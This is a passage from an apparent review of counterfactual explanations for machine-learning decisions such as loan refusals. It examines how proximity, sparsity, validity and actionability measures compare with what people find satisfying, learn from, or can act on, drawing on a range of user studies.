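The usual workaround is to find one counterfactual at a time, so each search chooses only d values. This works in the loan example, but an early choice can rule out better sets of counterfactuals. Suppose the closest option requires a guarantor and a direct debit. Of two slightly more distant options, one requires a guarantor and a savings account, and the other requires a direct debit and a permanent job. These two share no requirements, so they would give the applicant a real choice. A search that takes the closest option first and then forbids changes to its features would find neither.

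## Whether the measures match what people find useful

A counterfactual can score well on all five properties and still be of no use to a loan applicant. In 2021, Keane and colleagues surveyed about 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users, and only 7% in user studies that compared methods. They warned that "excellent computational explanations may not be good psychological explanations". Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, cite the survey's figures as a reason for running their own experiments.

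More user studies have appeared since then, but large gaps remain. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked the usual measures of effort from both a computational and a human perspective. They propose replacing human labellers with language models. This would be cheaper, but someone would still have to check the models' answers against people's.

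An explanation can be useful in three senses. People may like it, it may help them predict the model's other decisions, or it may help them get the decision they want. Experiments have tested all three, and the results don't always agree.

### What people say they like

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, 206 people each read the same 30 scenarios. In one, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn above average. The researchers took the scenarios from the output of real methods and altered some to widen the range of quality. Participants rated each scenario for overall satisfaction and seven qualities. Most scales ran from 1 to 6, but complexity ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. The researchers excluded ten people who failed the study's checks,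 which left 5,880 sets of ratings.

They then modelled satisfaction as a weighted sum of the seven qualities. The table shows how much predicted satisfaction changes when one rating rises by a point and the others stay the same.

| Quality | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Trust | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | +0.36 |
| Completeness | +0.17 |
| Complexity | +0.08 |
| Consistency | +0.07 |
| Fairness | +0.02 (not significant) |
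| Understandability | −0.07 |

Feasibility here means that the changes are realistic and the person could carry them out. Trust is the belief that the changes would bring about the desired outcome. Together, the seven ratings explained about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction, and nearly as much in scenarios not used to fit the model. Without feasibility and trust, the remaining ratings explained 58%.

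These results support the emphasis on actionability. They also give some indirect support to validity, although participants could judge only whether a change sounded as if it would work. The weights are hard to interpret because people who disliked an explanation tended to rate it low on most qualities. The study therefore can't show that making an explanation one point more feasible would raise satisfaction by 0.36.

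Only complexity varied largely independently of the other ratings. The researchers conclude that more detail need not make an explanation less satisfying. However, a weighted sum is a poor way to test the effect of a rating whose best value is in the middle of its scale. Suppose people gave a satisfaction of 5 to explanations with a complexity of 0, and 3 to equal numbers of explanations at −2 and 2. Complexity would strongly affect satisfaction, but its weight would be zero. The ratings show some of this pattern, with the most satisfying explanations clustered near 0 and unsatisfying ones more common at both extremes.

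For sparsity, this suggests that an explanation can be too short as well as too long, which fits the earlier finding that people preferred two or three changes to one. It doesn't show how many changes are best, because participants rated how complex an explanation felt, and the analysis didn't count the changed features. People may also like fuller explanations whether or not they are accurate. The same paper cites research by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes, even when the extra causes weren't true.

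The participants also didn't have to act on anything they rated. The woman in the example would need years to get her degree, and a rating made in a minute or two can't show whether she would finish it or earn more afterwards.

### Whether computed scores predict the ratings

Feasibility and trust in that study were opinions, so a search program couldn't calculate them. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested seven measures that a program can calculate, including sparsity, proximity and distance from the training data. A total of 167 people rated 85 valid counterfactuals about whether a mushroom was edible, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. About 24 people rated each one on five questions, and the researchers averaged the answers into a single quality score.

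Across all 85, only one measure correlated significantly with that score (0.31). It compares the counterfactual's distance from real members of the desired class with its distance from other classes. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. Some correlations were stronger within single datasets. For mushrooms, several measures, including sparsity and proximity, had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with some of the ratings. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease, none was significant.

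The researchers interpreted the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers don't mention reversing it. If they used the raw scores, the result means that people preferred more and larger changes. The correlations are weak overall either way.

The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven measures. Linear models generally did worse than guessing the average rating. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best model used three measures and explained 33% of the variation, and adding more measures made the predictions worse. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, models with many inputs tend to fit noise, so these results are weak evidence that combining the measures doesn't help predict ratings. The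 study was large enough to reliably detect correlations of 0.5 or more, but it could have missed weaker ones. It therefore gives good reason not to use any one of these measures as a substitute for asking people.

None of the seven measures covered actionability, the usual property closest to feasibility. Actionability could hardly have mattered for the mushroom dataset, because people can't change a mushroom's smell.

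Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, made the situation more personal by having participants enter their own details. The 362 participants were employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. They imagined applying to borrow a third of their annual income, and later received a rejection and five counterfactuals based on their details. They rated, from 1 to 7, whether each counterfactual was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would carry it out.

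Neither the number of changes nor the L1 distance was related to how reasonable the explanation seemed to people. People were most willing to act on the smallest changes, and their willingness fell as the changes grew, then levelled off. Some small changes seemed easy but unconvincing. One participant replied "That's it?" to a counterfactual that had a university degree instead of a junior college one.

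The sceptics had reason to doubt the explanations, because the suggested changes wouldn't have reversed the decision unless the applicant's income rose too. The lender's hidden rule compared the loan only with income, which the researchers left out of the profiles. They built each counterfactual from the profile of someone who earned a third more, but showed participants only the other differences, such as two more hours of teleworking a day. The study shows that people can find a small change hard to believe, but they might be more convinced by one that would have reversed the decision.

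### Choosing with personal weights

Tominaga and colleagues also found that individual differences helped explain the ratings, so a single distance for everyone may be the wrong measure. Rawal and Lakkaraju's method for learning personal weights, described in the section on proximity, had been tried only in simulation until Choudhury and colleagues tested it on people.

The researchers began with a pilot in which 20 online workers considered 20 refused loan applications and chose between two ways of reversing each refusal. In every pair, one option was closer by ordinary distance and the other by a distance with fixed weights that the researchers had chosen. The workers picked the option with the lower ordinary distance in about 63% of cases and the sparser option in about 69%. These are percentages of choices, although the paper at one point calls them percentages of participants.

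Guessing would have matched about half the choices, so ordinary distance carried some information. It did better than the researchers' weights, which matched only 36%. The researchers used only pairs on which the two distances disagreed, so these figures don't show how often ordinary distance would pick the preferred option in general.

The main study recruited 43 people, of whom 41 completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they made 25 choices between pairs of options, which the researchers used to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. The researchers used the second interview to test three hypotheses.

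The first was that people prefer options that are close by their own weights. In 15 new scenarios, participants chose between an option closer by ordinary distance and one closer by their personal weights. They picked the option closer by their personal weights 80.2% of the time. Only two of the 41 participants picked the option closer by ordinary distance in most scenarios.

The second hypothesis was that people have limits beyond which they reject a change altogether. The interviewer kept increasing the change in a participant's preferred option until the participant switched to the other option or refused both. One participant ruled out any raise above 20%, because it would mean finding a new job. With that limit, our loan applicant would reject candidate A, which needs a 25% raise, but could still consider C, which needs 15%. Weights alone can't represent such a limit, because they make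 a raise less attractive as it grows but never rule it out.

The third was that people prefer round numbers, such as an income of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29. Participants chose the rounded version about half the time, so rounding made no clear difference. One participant explained that people "prefer better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers".

The researchers combined the first two ideas into a model that discards options beyond a person's limits, then predicts that the person will choose the closest remaining option, measured by their own weights. They report that it predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, an accuracy of 84.37%. The interviews about limits covered 369 scenarios, but participants found both options acceptable in only 32. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also developed the model from the same interviews,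 and they acknowledge that it may fit those participants better than others.

The 80.2% figure is stronger evidence for personal weights, because it comes from about 600 choices and the researchers had estimated the weights in an earlier session. But both figures describe choices about imaginary loans. Many participants came through student mailing lists and personal contacts, and may never have had to work out how to raise their income after being refused a loan.

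### Learning to predict the model

People can like an explanation without learning much from it. *Predicting Satisfaction* cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler approaches.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) tested learning through a game in which participants ran a zoo for aliens. In each of several rounds, they chose a combination of plants to feed the aliens and then saw the pack grow or shrink. Participants learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

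The loan example suggests why. Someone who knows that A is the smallest change to income that works can tell that the bank would refuse an applicant earning 48 with the same debt. They couldn't tell this from D alone, because D changes both features and goes far past the boundary. But the game may have made plausibility look less useful than it is, because players couldn't know what a normal alien diet looks like, whereas people have some idea of what borrowers usually earn and owe.

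In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) used a more familiar task, estimating house prices in the Netherlands. They divided 236 people into four groups. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw either feature importance scores, single counterfactuals, or counterfactuals that gave a range for each feature. In the first part, participants saw a house's features, the model's predicted price and any explanation, and then estimated the true price. Only the group that saw ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanation.

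On the researchers' standardised scale, ranges reduced the error by 0.164 and single counterfactuals by 0.123, but they found no significant difference between the types of explanation. Ranges may still be better, as VanNostrand and colleagues found for loans. This result doesn't establish that, though the researchers call it clear evidence.

In the second part, participants had to predict the model's price without seeing it first, and none of the explanations made a significant difference. The explanations may have helped people use a prediction they could see without teaching them how the model worked. In the third part, people who had seen ranges let the model estimate the price for them more often, but only when they could see all the house's features. Relying on the model was often sensible here because participants tended to make larger errors on their own, but it would be a mistake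 with a worse model.

Other experiments have had better results. Choudhury and colleagues cite two by Warren and colleagues, with over 330 participants, in which people predicted a model's decisions better with counterfactuals than with no explanation. Whether counterfactuals teach people about a model seems to depend on the task.

### Getting the decision

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested whether explanations lead to successful plans. Participants played career counsellors helping students who had been turned down for internships. Each student was rated from 0 to 5 in each of four skills. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course raised one skill by one point. They aimed to get the student accepted as soon as possible and earned a larger bonus for faster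 success.

For each student, participants saw either the nearest counterfactual, which gave a set of skill ratings that would have been enough, or a list of "reason codes", which ranked the three most important skills but did not show how much any of them had to improve. Lenders already use similar lists.

The model did not account for when the courses ran. Following the explanation directly took two semesters in half the tasks and three in the other half, where a different plan would have worked in two. The table gives the results for the 100 participants in the analysis.

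| Result | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who preferred it | 74% | 26% |
| Successful reapplications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed, timetable fits the explanation | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed, timetable conflicts with it | 2.90 | 2.47 |

Most people preferred the counterfactuals but were no more successful with them. When the timetable conflicted with the explanation, their plans were also slower, because most of them followed the counterfactual closely even though they could see that it would take three semesters. With reason codes, they more often considered the timetable and found a faster plan.

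In a later experiment with 102 participants, two counterfactuals led to more successful reapplications than reason codes did. This supports offering more than one option, although plans made with the counterfactuals were still slower than those made with reason codes when the timetable conflicted with the advice.

Upadhyay and colleagues deliberately created the conflict, so the experiment shows that counterfactuals can lead people to worse plans but not how often they do. A ranking of three skills is also unusually informative when there are only four and the model is linear, and would be much less informative for a model with 20 interacting features. Still, real applicants often know things the bank doesn't, such as when their next pay review is, so the problem could easily arise outside the laboratory.

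### Why the properties rank differently

Proximity is most useful for learning how the model decides, because the nearest counterfactual marks the edge of what the model accepts. It is a weakness for someone trying to get a loan, because an applicant who only just reaches that edge could be refused if the model changes. Whether people prefer small changes depends on what researchers ask them, since a small change can seem easy to make but too trivial to explain a refusal.

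Sparsity helps people learn, because changing one feature at a time shows what that feature does. But an applicant trying to get a loan may find two moderate changes easier to make than one large one, and people rating how satisfying an explanation is may find one that changes a single feature incomplete.

A counterfactual must be valid to help someone understand the model or get a loan, but people may like an invalid one if it sounds convincing. Actionability matters most for getting the decision a person wants. It also seems to matter a great deal to whether people like an explanation, but less to whether they learn from it. Diverse counterfactuals can help people both understand the model and get the decision they want, at least while the list is short enough to avoid choice overload.

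The experiments cover only parts of this ranking. None followed real applicants after a refusal, so the evidence on outcomes comes from a simulated task in which taking a course required only a click.

### No agreed rule for choosing measures

Stefanowski argues that there are no clear guidelines for choosing which measures to use beyond validity. Researchers often build a method to do well on particular measures and then show that it beats earlier methods on them. This comparison shows that the search works, but not that people need counterfactuals that score well on those measures. Even very similar methods can produce counterfactuals that change quite different features.

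Stefanowski does not consider simple satisfaction questionnaires sufficient. The paper describes a survey of 148 people about explanations of image classifiers. In early trials, differences in how the methods drew their results confused participants, so the researcher had to redraw all the explanations in one style before people could compare them fairly. Stefanowski recommends trying out studies on a small group first and adding questions that check whether participants' answers are accurate, which would help separate people who understood an explanation from those who only liked it.
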